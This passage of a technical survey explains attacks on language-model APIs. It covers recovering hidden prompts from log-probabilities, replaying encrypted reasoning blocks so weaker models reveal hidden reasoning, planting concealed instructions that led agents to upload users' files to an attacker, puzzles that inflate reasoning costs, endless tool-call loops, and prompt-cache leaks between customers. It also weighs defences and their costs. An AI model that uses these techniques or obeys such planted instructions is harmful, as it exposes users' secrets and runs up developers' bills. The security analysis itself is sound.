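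An earlier method, Logit2Text, used the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, but only for the first position in the answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this meant collecting 100,277 log-probabilities per prompt. PILS needs far fewer because most of them are redundant. In the four-token example, suppose an attacker who already has columns A and B learns that a new prompt gives "Sorry" a logit of 4 and "Sunny" a logit of 0. Only 2A − B fits, so the other two logits must be 2 and −2. An inverter loses no information if it receives only the first two. Nazir and colleagues put the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,600, based on earlier work by some of the same researchers. At that width, PILS could cover 21 positions in the answer with fewer log-probabilities than Logit2Text uses for one.

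The later positions help because chat models tend to repeat parts of a prompt, often in different words, as they answer. The table shows how often each method exactly recovered coding prompts sent to Llama 2 Chat.

| Method | What the attacker collects | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Logit2Text, improved version | Probabilities at one position | 8.2% |
| Output2prompt | Text only | 16.9% |
| PILS | Probabilities at one position | 3.2% |
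| PILS | Probabilities at 16 positions | 23.4% |
| PILS | Probabilities at 64 positions | 60.5% |

The reported improvement from 17% to 60% is therefore a comparison with a method that reads only text. Probabilities from a single position were less useful than the text, and most of the gain came from using many positions. The 60% result was also the most favourable case. On prompts similar to the training data, PILS recovered 51% exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On conversational requests published by Anthropic, it recovered 13%, compared with 6.6%. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert than Llama 2 Chat. An inverter trained on 16 positions and given 32 recovered 22% of coding prompts for Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 57% for Llama 2 Chat.

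System instructions, the most likely target, were much harder to recover than user prompts. Nazir and colleagues scored the recovered text with token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of the prompt's tokens that were recovered. On two collections of system prompts, PILS scored 38 and 34 out of 100, compared with 25 and 32 for the text-only method. The difference on the second collection is within the margin of error. At these scores, an attacker would get some of the prompt's vocabulary but rarely a usable copy of the instructions.

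PILS also requires the attacker to obtain the log-probabilities of about h fixed tokens at every position, with the hidden prompt in place. A traveller using the site's chat window can't request these, so the attack requires an application that passes the settings for requesting them through to the model.

Training the inverter takes even more data. Nazir and colleagues used 2 million prompts, with 16 positions per answer and about 4,200 values per position, for a total of roughly 130 billion log-probabilities. They could compute these because they ran the Llama models themselves, but collecting them through a commercial API would be impractical. Training on an open model and attacking a different one didn't work well either. An inverter trained on Llama 2 scored 38 on Mistral 7B Instruct, below the text-only method's 61.

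### Recovery from text alone

Attacks that use only the model's text output need no special settings. The simplest is to ask the model to repeat its prompt. Nazir and colleagues found that the best of several such requests recovered 61.5% of coding prompts from the base version of Llama 2, more than PILS did. These requests recovered none exactly from the chat version, which its developers had trained to follow instructions instead of continuing the text.

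Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, trained an encoder that converts a model's answers into a form from which the same model can reconstruct the prompt. The attacker sees only text but needs a copy of the model's weights. This is realistic when a company, such as DeepSeek, publishes its weights and also runs a public service. On average, the method scored 4.77 points higher than earlier ones on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a 100-point scale.

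In Ye and colleagues' tests, Output2prompt recovered only 4% of user prompts exactly and no system prompts. However, its recovered system prompts scored 91 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the originals, so an attacker may learn what the instructions say without learning their wording. Nazir and colleagues left out this kind of measure because scores tend to be high for every method. But the earlier methods that Ye and colleagues tested scored from 44 to 91 on system prompts, so the measure did separate good attempts from bad ones in their tests.

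Ye and colleagues found that common defences gave limited protection. Hiding the probabilities can't stop attackers from recovering a hidden prompt from the model's answers, because the prompt has to influence those answers to be useful. Developers can reduce the harm by keeping passwords and other secrets out of the prompt.

### Defences and their costs

Removing logit bias would stop PILS and the attacks by Carlini and colleagues. But developers use the setting to keep answers within a required format, and researchers use it to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. A provider could instead let callers list tokens the model may not output, which would preserve some of these uses. It could also limit how many times a caller may apply a bias to the same prompt. But to stop an attacker from spreading queries over many accounts, it would have to track every customer's prompts, which creates a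 privacy risk.

When an API hides log-probabilities, developers lose a measure of the model's confidence. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented log-probabilities to Google's customers as a way to build more reliable applications. One developer wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that they had used log-probabilities to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, and lost this check after switching to GPT-5 mini. Another reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that a working classifier had begun to return errors.

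Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered weights less accurate, but enough noise to stop the attack could also make the model's answers worse. The noise has to be the same whenever someone repeats a prompt, or an attacker could average it away. The structure of the noise also matters. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) describes a test on Mistral-7B in which multiplying each row of the logit matrix by random noise significantly degraded the output without impeding the attack. Multiplying a row by any nonzero number leaves the matrix's rank unchanged. Storing weights at lower precision also introduces small errors, but Carlini and colleagues still found the same width for LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

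A provider could also change the last layer. The attack works because the model's width, h, is smaller than its vocabulary, so one option is to insert a nonlinear layer wider than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrix after that layer would need more than 10 billion weights, which is more than LLaMA 7B has in total. A less demanding option is to add extra columns to W after training and feed them random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. This misleads an attacker about the model's size and should hardly affect its answers.

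### What the main APIs expose at the end of 2026

The newest models from the three largest providers return fewer token probabilities than their predecessors, or none. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether the missing probabilities were a fault. The reply was that they "are no longer returned for 3.X models" by design. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

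Anthropic accepts requests written for OpenAI's API but ignores their log-probability and logit-bias settings, according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page. On Claude 4.7 and later models, a temperature below 1 returns an error, so a caller can't make the model always choose its most likely token. This restriction would also make it harder to infer logits from the chosen tokens.

OpenAI still exposes the most. Its *Create chat completion* documents both log-probabilities and a logit bias from −100 to 100, but warns that support differs between models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they turn reasoning off, which they can do in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither this guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives security as the reason for the restrictions.

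The documentation doesn't always match what the servers do. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one and gave a server error when asked for two. Another developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4.

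## Reusing encrypted reasoning outside its conversation

A model may need its earlier reasoning at the next request, so providers can't just withhold it, though they can protect token probabilities by returning fewer of them. Many APIs therefore give the caller the reasoning in an encrypted block. Until the summer of 2026, callers could move these blocks into other conversations, and researchers did so to read reasoning that the providers wanted to keep secret.

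### Why providers hand over text they want to hide

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons for hiding a model's reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it may contain private data or harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer. Most large providers therefore show at most a summary.

But a model often has to continue from its earlier reasoning. When the weather assistant calls the weather function, it has already worked out which city and unit the traveller wants, and the function's result arrives in a new request. The provider could store the reasoning on its own servers between the two requests, but this costs money, and some customers don't allow the provider to keep their data. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning by default when a developer has turned off storage or has a zero-retention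 arrangement. When a later request includes the encrypted reasoning, the server decrypts it for the model.

### What the encryption guarantees

No provider had published the details of its method by July 2026, but the blocks behave like the output of authenticated encryption with associated data, a standard technique. The server has a secret key K, which it uses to encrypt the reasoning r and compute a short tag t:

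c = Encrypt(K, n, r)

t = Tag(K, n, a, c)

Here c is the encrypted text, n is a number the server uses only once, and a is the associated data. The tag protects the associated data, such as the model's name, from changes, but the encryption doesn't hide it. When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag and rejects the block if the result differs from t.

A caller without K can't read the reasoning or change any part of the block unnoticed. The tag therefore proves that the provider made the block, but not that the block belongs in the current conversation, because an exact copy passes the same check in any conversation.

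### Blocks that worked in other accounts

The cryptographer Matthew Green tested this on the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs in May 2026. Changing the encrypted data always produced an error, but sending an unmodified block from another session did not, even when that session belonged to a different account (Green, 2026, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*). Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers.

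A server can accept a block without the model using it, and most of the blocks Green replayed had no visible effect. In one test, however, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and the number then appeared in a new session on another account that had received the block, so the model had evidently read the block. Green had less success with data that the model had instructions to keep secret in the first session, because it mostly followed those instructions in the new sessions too.

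Green also found a leak that better encryption wouldn't fix. Suppose the travel site's instructions contain a secret discount code. A user might get the assistant to reason for much longer if one bit of the code is 1 than if it is 0, while giving the same visible answer either way. The length of the encrypted block then reveals the bit. So do the token count and the response time, and even someone using a chat window can measure the response time. Green extracted secrets from test applications this way, but tried and failed to extract the providers' own system prompts, apparently because their APIs don't add any.

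OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce the findings. Anthropic saw no security implications in them, but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions or accounts, but couldn't name a serious attack that this would prevent.

### The weakest model that can read a block

Panfilov and colleagues found such an attack within about two months. They added Google's API to the tests and distinguished three forms of compatibility:

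- **Across sessions:** a caller can reuse a block in a different conversation, or in a different order.
- **Across users:** a caller can use a block from someone else's account.
- **Across models:** one model can read a block that another model produced.

Compatibility has ordinary uses, such as letting a developer switch to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation. This table shows how far it extended among the models tested in July 2026.

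| Provider | Which models could read which blocks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every model could read every other model's blocks, except that only Claude Fable 5 could read its own |
| OpenAI | The three GPT-5.6 models could read one another's blocks and those of older models, which could read only their own |
| Google | Every model could read every other model's blocks |

Providers train their strongest models to keep their reasoning private, but smaller models often have weaker protection. Panfilov and colleagues obtained blocks from Claude Opus 4.8 and got the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to write out the contents. Since an attacker can choose among all the models that can read a block, the chance of a leak is

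P(leak) = max P(m reveals the block), over every model m that can read it

Suppose Opus would reveal its reasoning once in 1,000 attempts and Haiku would reveal it nine times in ten. An attacker can give Opus's encrypted reasoning to Haiku, so the extra training that Opus received makes no difference. In the tests, one fixed instruction was enough to make Haiku 4.5 reveal the reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a more capable model, took several instructions and repeated attempts. The attack failed on Fable 5's encrypted reasoning because no weaker model could read it.

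### How closely the recovered text matched

The researchers couldn't compare the recovered text with the original, so they compared lengths. They gave each model 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and recorded how many reasoning tokens the API reported, which they assumed was accurate because providers bill for them. They then recovered the reasoning and counted its tokens using the same model. For most problems, the two counts were close.

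This is good evidence that the smaller models weren't just writing summaries, but weaker evidence that they copied every word, because a close paraphrase could be about as long as the original. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify every token. But a close paraphrase would be enough for most of the harms they describe.

### Secrets in public transcripts

Developers sometimes publish transcripts from coding agents, AI systems that read a code project, edit it and run commands. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public transcripts from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded the 315,320 reasoning blocks in them. An AI judge found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but 4.9% of the transcripts had at least one such block.

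These totals include benchmark tests in which the agents handled the details of invented people. The genuine sessions still contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

Most of this information was also exposed without the attack. By a broader count, the reasoning in genuine sessions contained 704 private items, and 640 of them also appeared in the published conversations, where anyone could have read them. The researchers suggest that the other 64 came from the model's memory, or that users had deleted them from the visible text before publishing. The decoding model may also have invented some of them.

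When a user asked an agent to clean up a project before publication, the agent often restated secrets in its reasoning because it listed what it had to remove. The user could then delete every password from the visible transcript and still publish them in the encrypted blocks. Users can't read or edit these blocks, so deleting the blocks is the only safe option.

### Harmful details and hidden instructions

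The attack has four main consequences.

| Consequence | Attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a copy on the hidden reasoning | API customer | Reasoning recovered from all three providers' models |
| Reading other people's secrets | Outsider with an API account | Public transcripts |
| Getting harmful details that the answer omits | API customer | One example, about stealing cars |
| Planting hidden instructions | Outsider with an API account | Two demonstrations |

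Providers train models mainly to keep harmful details out of their answers, so those details can still appear in the reasoning. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, which would make it harder to monitor.

An attacker can plant an instruction by getting a provider's model to reason about it and keeping the genuine block that results, so they don't have to forge one. In the weather example, the block might contain reasoning that the assistant should always recommend a certain umbrella shop. The attacker puts the block in a shared transcript, and a victim who continues the conversation sends it to the model, which treats it as its own earlier reasoning. Because the block is encrypted, the victim can't read the instruction and a filter that checks visible text can't detect it.

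In one demonstration, GPT-5.6 Sol received an encrypted reasoning block from o4-mini about backing up presentation files to an attacker's server, along with an unrelated request for a script that adds a slide. It wrote a script that also uploaded the presentation. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 continued a long research task from a poisoned transcript and uploaded its notes after every change. The researchers don't report how often such attacks succeed.

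### Binding a block to its conversation

The repair is to include the context in the associated data:

a = (account, model, H(system instructions, tools, earlier messages))

*H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. When a block comes back, the server computes *a* from the new request, so the tag matches only if the context is the same.

| What the caller does | What changes in a | Result |
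|---|---|---|
| Adds a new question after the block | Nothing | Accepted |
| Changes "Tokyo" to "Osaka" in an earlier question | The fingerprint | Rejected |
| Sends the block from another account | The account | Rejected |
| Sends the block to a smaller model | The model | Rejected |

Such a strict check would also reject some honest requests. Developers shorten long conversations by replacing early turns with a summary, split one conversation into two, or move to a cheaper model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore propose a looser scheme that ties each block to its account, its session and the block before it. Leaving out the random values they add for security, the fingerprint of each block is

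h(n + 1) = H(account, session, h(n))

The provider could then check the order of the remaining blocks after a developer removes old turns. An attacker could still replay a whole session to a compatible model in its original order, but one captured block would no longer be enough.

Blocks that people have already published contain no such context. A provider can protect them only by retiring the old keys, which would also stop honest customers from resuming stored conversations. The researchers suggest a transition period in which customers can prove that a session is theirs and have its blocks reissued.

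Binding also can't stop the owner of an unchanged conversation from asking the model to reveal its earlier reasoning. The model has to read the block to use it, so it must also learn to refuse such requests. A provider could avoid handing out blocks by storing the reasoning on its own servers and giving the caller a random identifier, but it couldn't do this for customers who forbid storage.

### What the providers changed

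Panfilov and colleagues reported the attack to all three providers before publishing. Their methods then stopped working, and by August 2026 the researchers could no longer reproduce the main results.

Anthropic introduced a check on earlier messages with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Its help article *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a reasoning block, and that this was a common way to gather material for training other models. OpenAI also describes its restrictions as a safeguard against such copying.

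| What has changed since the model produced the block | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 models |
|---|---|---|
| The text of an earlier message | Error, or block dropped if the developer chooses | Block dropped |
| The account or organisation | Block dropped | Block dropped |
| The model, to an older and weaker one | Block dropped | Block dropped |

The two companies' rules differ in the details. OpenAI lets a developer delete whole earlier items without losing later reasoning, but doesn't let them edit those items. It also drops a block when the end user changes, if the developer labels requests with an identifier for each user. If the developer never includes the identifier, OpenAI can't tell users apart and the block passes this check.

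Anthropic's protection depends on the model and the age of the account. The check on earlier messages applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models. Anthropic limits it to newer accounts on those models because it sees the most abuse from new accounts. Blocks from Opus 5.5 aren't tied to an account. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Haiku 4.5 can still read blocks from Opus 4.8, the pair of models in the original attack. Something other than binding must therefore have stopped the attack on that pair, perhaps the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect attempts at copying.

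Google has published less about its response. Its guide to encrypted reasoning, *Thought signatures*, explains that Gemini 3 rejects requests that lack a required block from the current turn. It also gives developers a placeholder for conversations they import from another company's model. These rules help the model continue its work, but they don't tie a block to an account or a conversation. The evidence that Google fixed the problem is that Panfilov and colleagues' attack stopped working.

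### What binding breaks for developers

Many ordinary programs edit a conversation's history, for example by summarising old turns, inserting reminders or changing the available tools partway through. Anthropic warns that its check can affect these programs, and it now offers ways to make such changes without altering earlier messages. Developers can instead let the API drop the affected reasoning blocks, but the model may then have to repeat its reasoning, which uses more tokens. A developer who removes a password from the history must also remove every later reasoning block, since any of them might repeat the password.

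OpenAI's check on organisations was causing problems before Green's experiments. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes failures in February 2026 involving LiteLLM, software that distributes requests among several accounts or server regions. Follow-up requests failed when they reached a different organisation from the one that had produced the encrypted reasoning. In *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had reached a usage limit switched to another account and couldn't continue the same coding session. The check can't have covered every case, because Green later moved blocks between accounts successfully.

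These problems would disappear if providers stopped hiding the reasoning, and Panfilov and colleagues give arguments for and against doing so. Hiding the reasoning lets a model think about harmful material without showing it to users. But users can't see what private data the reasoning contains, and the summaries they receive can mislead them. On one mathematics problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described a step-by-step solution, but the recovered text showed that the model began by recalling the answer from memory. The researchers suggest that providers consider revealing the reasoning of older models. Another option is to delete the reasoning after each turn. Several providers already support this, but the model then can't build on that reasoning later.

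### Training copies on a model's output

Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Including the original model's reasoning shows the new model how each answer was reached, token by token. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov that trained Qwen2.5-7B on GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 10,000 prompts. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.4% on a mathematics test after training on the answers alone, and 76.0% when reconstructed reasoning was added. That reasoning was approximated from the visible answers and summaries, so genuine reasoning might help more. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 long blocks with Haiku 4.5 would have cost about $720.

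They also looked for signs that developers had already trained open models on such reasoning. When they started Kimi-K3's reasoning with the first 1% of Opus 4.8's, Kimi-K3's visible answers became more like Opus's on 29 of 30 problems. Inkling, another open model, showed no comparable change. This is suggestive, but the researchers stress that it can't establish distillation. Kimi-K3 might have picked up Claude's style in some other way.

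Binding protects only the reasoning, so a competitor can still train on the answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against this and found that none worked reliably against every attack tested. Altering the answers to make them worse training material helped against some attacks but hardly affected others. Hidden marks in the answers often didn't carry over to the copied model. Detectors could recognise artificially generated questions but had much more trouble with natural-looking ones.

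Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examined antidistillation sampling, which changes a model's choice of tokens to make its output less useful for training a copy. The altered output often contained repetitive passages. Deleting these before training made the copy significantly more accurate and required no extra queries. Libon and colleagues argue that developers of such defences should state how many queries and distinct prompts they assume an attacker has, and which API features, such as prefill or log-probabilities, the attacker can use.

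## Requests that attack the servers running a model

A request can harm the service that runs a model even when the model's answer looks normal. It can run up a developer's bill, reveal what another customer has sent, or crash the server. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop these attacks, because the requests don't have to ask for anything harmful.

### Why reasoning costs money

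A model can process a whole prompt at once but has to run again for each token it writes, so providers generally charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. Reasoning counts as output, even when the provider hides it:

cost = input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

How much a model reasons depends on the text it reads, some of which an outsider may have written. Suppose the travel site's assistant looks up Tokyo's climate on a web page that also contains a long number puzzle. The model may solve the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then describe the climate correctly. The site's developer pays for the extra tokens, and the traveller notices at most a delay.

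Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, looked for puzzles that make models reason at length. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which most people find far harder. They suggest that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps they can check, because the models try again after each failed check.

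They then planted a decision problem of this kind in text that nine models read before answering questions. The table shows results for five of the models on 100 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions, and 100 from SQuAD, a reading test.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, FreshQA | Correct, FreshQA | Reasoning tokens, SQuAD | Correct, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 100% → 100% |
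| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 97% → 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 89% → 87% | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 100% → 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 97% → 98% |

The increase on SQuAD was 46-fold mainly because o1 needed few reasoning tokens there without the attack. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens in all five of the researchers' tests. Without the puzzle, it used between 160 and 1,300, so the increase ranged from 6-fold to 46-fold. The number of added tokens is a better guide to the effect on the bill.

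The attack usually changed accuracy by only a few points, in either direction, but sometimes it lowered accuracy enough to notice. Grok's score on SQuAD fell from 100% to 90%, and Claude 3.7's score on a set of murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. But their evidence on OpenAI's models is mixed. GPT-5 used more tokens than the older o3-mini on FreshQA (3,610 vs. 2,180) but fewer on SQuAD (2,940 vs. 4,900).

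### A worked bill

Suppose 100,000 questions a month lead the assistant to the page with the puzzle. Kumar and colleagues give mid-2026 prices of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. With their FreshQA token counts, GPT-5's reasoning would normally cost

100,000 × 560 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $560

and the puzzle would raise this to $3,610. Fable 5's 3,900 tokens per question would cost $19,500. The planted text also adds about 340 input tokens to each question, a small expense by comparison.

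Reasoning can account for the smaller part of a coding agent's cost. The researchers planted puzzles in skill files, which are instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Claude Code's reasoning rose from 225 to 622 tokens, but its output rose from 2,495 to 10,545 because it also wrote extra files to work on the puzzle. In OpenCode, running the Kimi K2.6 model, reasoning grew from 722 to 9,175 tokens. The finished programs passed all their tests in every case.

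### Agents that keep calling tools

An agent's bill also depends on how many times it calls the model. The program resends the conversation with each call, so the developer pays again for every earlier tool result. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, the input over N calls is

total input = N × P + T × N(N − 1) / 2

If the prompt is 1,000 tokens and each result is 500, ten calls use 32,500 input tokens and twenty use 115,000, about three and a half times as many.

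*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls the results of a tool that the developer already uses. The tool returns padded text and gives the agent a reason to ask for the next page. The most expensive of 69 attack sessions cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions, though the ordinary sessions had a different task, so the comparison isn't exact. When the researchers reran the same tasks with and without the old tool results in the history, keeping them raised the cost by only 21% to 36%. Much of the difference between attack and ordinary sessions therefore seems to come from how long the attack keeps the agent working.

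A malicious tool can also make queries to an agent more expensive. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes tool servers that drew agents into long exchanges and raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times, while the agents still completed the task correctly. These tests used simulated tools and short tasks.

The attacker may even be a paying customer. Companies that sell business software often charge a flat subscription and pay for the model themselves. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which such a customer adds a status tool and asks the agent to confirm that some background work has finished. The work never finishes, so the agent keeps checking. On one task, Qwen3.8-27B made 200 tool calls instead of five and stopped only because it reached the limit. With a limit of 40 turns, the same attack produced 40 calls.

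In the most extreme case, a selected task with a simulated backend, Claude Sonnet 5 sent about 94 times as many requests to the connected software as usual. Across five sets of business tasks, the average increase was about fourfold for Sonnet 5 and about nineteenfold for Qwen. Every attacked run passed the checks for its original task, so a provider that monitors only whether tasks succeed would miss the attack.

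### Budgets and the work they interrupt

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes enforced budgets as the most direct defence. A server can limit the tokens in an answer, the number of tool calls, the running time or the total cost. Instructing a model to reason briefly also saves money on ordinary questions, but according to the survey, researchers have not yet established whether this works against an attacker who adapts to it.

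Filters are less dependable because a puzzle isn't harmful text. None of the three guardrails that Kumar and colleagues tested flagged the attack. Having another model paraphrase the retrieved text worked better. On a set of multi-step questions, it cut reasoning from 3,710 tokens to 250, but accuracy was 50%, compared with 60% without an attack. The researchers also suggest setting the amount of reasoning based on the user's question alone, before the model reads anything untrusted.

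Resource limits must be loose enough to let legitimate tasks finish. Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks and stopped all of them with combined limits on prompt size, prompt growth, tool calls and cost. But the middle setting for the tool-call limit also interrupted all 60 of their long legitimate tasks. In a separate test with only a fixed cost limit of $0.10, 13 of 24 tasks finished. Nine of the other 11 reached the limit, each after completing nine of its ten steps.

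The agent finished 22 tasks when the researchers released up to $0.16 as it completed verified steps. They didn't test a fixed budget of $0.16, so the larger budget alone may explain the improvement.

Shortening the history reduces the bill without stopping the agent, but deleting too much can prevent it from finishing. On tasks that required earlier results, agents succeeded 2 times out of 12 when the program deleted those results. When the program replaced them with short summaries, agents succeeded 10 times out of 12 with one provider and 11 with the other.

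### Why a cached prompt answers sooner

Servers can save computation by reusing work across requests, but this may reveal one customer's prompts to another. As a model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. In a chat model, these numbers depend only on the text up to that token. Two prompts with the same opening therefore have the same keys and values for that opening, so the server can use prefix caching, which means storing them and skipping the calculation next time.

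The server must process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token of an answer. If it has already stored the first 4,750 tokens of a 5,000-token prompt, it needs to process only the last 250, so the answer usually starts sooner.

To find stored work, a server divides the prompt into blocks and gives each one a fingerprint. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the usual scheme, where H is a hash function:

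h(0) = H(block 0)

h(j) = H(h(j − 1), block j)

Each fingerprint depends on all the text before it, so a match means the prompts are identical up to that point. But the formula for the fingerprint doesn't include the customer's identity, so a rival that had obtained what appear to be the travel site's secret instructions could send them to the same provider and time the response. A fast first token suggests someone has recently used those instructions.

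### Testing 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used two accounts and prompts of 5,000 random letters, which no other customer would have sent by chance. One account sent a prompt up to 25 times. The other then sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical and asked for a one-token answer, so the total response time was the time to the first token. For comparison, they timed entirely new prompts.

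They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible time t, the test compares the share of responses that arrived within t:

D = max over t of [F_shared(t) − F_new(t)]

If 70% of the shared prompts and 20% of the new ones get a response within 0.4 seconds, D is at least 0.5. Without caching, both groups should have the same distribution of response times, and D should be small. The researchers reported caching only if a D as large as the one they measured had less than a one in 100 million probability of arising by chance. With 250 response times in each group, D must be at least about 0.27, or slightly more after their correction for running several tests.

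Researchers found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search, not a chat model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared a cache only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

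The test can miss a cache, so the count of eight is a minimum. DeepSeek's API, for example, reported that it had reused stored text, but its response times showed no measurable difference.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the affected model before the study appeared.

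The researchers couldn't use timing to read an unknown prompt one token at a time. One wrong guess ruins every later one, and each guess is stored in the cache, so repeating one may produce a fast response even if the guess doesn't match the prompt.

### How relays bring the leak back

A provider that separates its customers' caches can still leak information when customers reach it through another company. Relays such as OpenRouter forward requests to many providers, often using one provider account for all their customers. The provider then treats those customers as one and does not separate their caches.

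Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested this without measuring time, because many APIs report how many input tokens came from the cache. Two customers of a relay, Alice and Bob, sent four requests to OpenAI:

| Request | Tokens read from the cache |
|---|---|
| Alice sends a new prompt | 0 |
| Bob sends the same prompt | 1,408 |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 |
| Bob sends an unrelated prompt | 0 |

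The second row shows the leak. The other two later requests confirm that the cache worked and that it didn't treat every request as a match. The researchers got this result with all five relay programs they ran when the two customers shared a provider account. On OpenRouter, they found cache sharing for 12 of 28 popular models. One model showed none on the route tested, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested.

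They also recovered an unknown text that Gu and colleagues' timing method could not have read reliably. The text had eight words, each chosen from four known candidates, and the experiment took 258 requests, including controls. With 2,048 candidates per word, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests. The experiment shows that reading a prompt is possible on a favourable route, but this is still far from reading arbitrary private text.

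### Separate caches and their price

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They expected this to keep many of the benefits of caching, since different people's prompts rarely share long openings. That assumption is weaker for AI agents, whose prompts often begin with thousands of tokens of identical instructions and tool descriptions.

Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of separation by replaying 5,713 requests placed after the public instructions of five agents. Complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything. Sharing only the public instructions cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than sharing everything. This requires the operator to know exactly where the private text begins. The division also has to fall between two cache blocks, or a shared block will contain some private tokens.

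A relay can't always arrange this alone. OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic's own API separates them by workspace and allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A relay with thousands of customers would need providers to let it label each request by customer and to keep a separate cache for each label.

Providers could also hide the speed difference. If they delayed every cached response, they would still save computation, but customers would lose the faster replies. *Mirage* (2026) proposes disguising the timing only when the pattern of requests looks like probing. Neither method would stop the attack on relays unless the API also hid the number of cached tokens, which customers use to check their bills.

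### An unchecked list of numbers in vLLM

Some requests exploit ordinary programming errors in the server before the model runs. One example involves vLLM, a widely used program for running open models. A model normally begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, but vLLM can let a caller send embeddings directly instead of text.

A request can send its numbers in a sparse format, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. A day's rainfall in Tokyo might be "hour 3: 2 mm", with every other hour left out. To rebuild the full list, a program makes a list of 24 zeros and writes 2 in the third position. If an entry is for hour 30, a program that doesn't check positions may write past the end of the list and overwrite memory used for something else.

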